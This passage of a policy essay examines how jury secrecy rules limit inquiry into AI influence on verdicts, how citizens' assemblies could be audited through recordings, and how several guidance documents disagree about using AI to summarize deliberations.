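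The Supreme Court has applied the rule strictly. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), it refused to let jurors testify that members of the jury had been drinking and using drugs during the trial. It added one major exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), for clear statements that a juror relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The secrecy is valuable because jurors may speak more freely if nobody can question them later, the losing side has less reason to harass them, and verdicts become final.

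These rules limit what an inquiry into AI influence can establish, even when everyone suspects it. If a juror reads a chatbot's answer aloud, another juror can report that it happened, since the answer is outside information, but neither can testify that it changed the verdict.

An approved tool could be even harder to investigate. Suppose a court allowed an AI program to summarize the evidence for jurors, and the summary played down the alibi. The exceptions cover outside information and influence that reached the jury improperly, and a judge might decide that a summary the court had authorized was neither outside nor improper. Jurors then couldn't testify about it at all. No court seems to have faced this question. A log of the program's output would help, because it wouldn't depend on a juror's testimony, but if it included the jurors' own questions, it might reveal the deliberations that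 the rule protects. These difficulties are a strong argument for testing any jury tool beforehand and for keeping tools that generate language out of the jury room.

### Assemblies that record themselves

Rules of evidence don't stop an assembly from recording its discussions or interviewing members afterwards. Auditors can use a recording to compare a summary with what people said, and to see whether a phrase first appeared in an AI recap and then spread among the members. This makes an assembly much easier to audit than a jury, but auditors still can't tell from a recording or a log what the group would have decided without the tool. Interviews are less useful than they seem because people often don't notice what influenced them.

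Recording may make members less candid. A resident who wants to admit that she has changed her mind about a refugee center, or to describe a relative's addiction, may keep quiet when a phone on the table is recording. DemocracyNext argues that good deliberation depends on trust and on people's willingness to share feelings and tolerate conflict, and notes that members quite often cry. Members can be allowed to pause the recording, as in Esch, but then any later audit will lack what they said during the pause. Nobody seems to have measured how much recording inhibits people. Researchers could record a random half of the tables and ask members of every table, in an anonymous survey, what they had held back.

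Some AI tools require more intrusive audits than others. Auditors can check a speaking queue without recording what members say, and they can check a briefing tool using only the questions members ask it. They need the whole transcript to check a summarizer or a facilitator that responds to what members say, because they can't judge a recap without the conversation. The tools most likely to rephrase members' views therefore also require the most intrusive audits.

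Organizers can reduce the privacy risk by leaving out names, giving the transcript only to an independent auditor, and deleting it on a fixed date. Weinberg wants the law to keep such data within the jurisdiction of the democratic process and to ban commercial use without explicit democratic authorization. Deletion is harder once a company has trained a model on the recordings. The OECD notes that removing personal information from AI systems can be difficult and expensive, so the contract should forbid such training from the start.

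### Where the guidance disagrees

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which includes both OECD chapters above, is advice for governments. Weinberg writes mainly about public institutions, and DemocracyNext about the people who run assemblies. Enríquez and colleagues address AI researchers and argue that AI should facilitate deliberation at scale.

| | DemocracyNext | OECD | Weinberg | Enríquez and colleagues |
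|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Members who leave better able to deliberate | Wider participation, with guardrails | Institutions able to govern the tools | Good deliberation for far more people |
| AI summaries | A first draft for members to revise | Useful, if staff learn to question them | Only if tests show that dissent survives | Useful at scale, with human validation |
| Power for participants | Doing the sorting and judging themselves | Redress and low-tech alternatives | Correcting summaries before officials see them | Refusing AI help and flagging errors |
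| Control of the tool | Public or open models of known origin | No lock-in, and ownership of the data | Publicly governed platforms and real audits | Open platforms that communities can audit |

They agree on a lot, including human oversight and some form of openness, but disagree most sharply about using AI to sort and summarize what people said. Enríquez and colleagues count this among the main ways AI could extend deliberation, because software can replace the teams of facilitators who would otherwise read thousands of contributions. DemocracyNext treats outsourcing that work as a loss in itself, since members learn to deliberate by doing it. Its test, from the scientist David Krakauer, is whether people keep a skill when the tool is gone, as people who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without it.

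That test needs evidence that nobody has yet collected in assemblies. DemocracyNext cites an experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on math and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it, and it calls for long-term studies of assembly members. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools have worked in carefully designed settings, but that doesn't show they work reliably elsewhere.

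The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern forums of different sizes. Without AI, a consultation with 50,000 responses might get a hurried reading of a sample, or never take place. The OECD calls this the risk of inaction. In a 40-member assembly without AI, members would spend an afternoon sorting cards with a facilitator, which gives them practice and lets them see how each theme came about.

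Enríquez and colleagues argue for AI at scale, but they want language models kept at arm's length from formal decisions and see their main value in informal public discussion. They also prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people wrote to AI that writes the statement itself. An assembly that sends official recommendations to a government is closer to formal decision-making than to online debate, so their argument gives little support to letting a model draft its recommendations.
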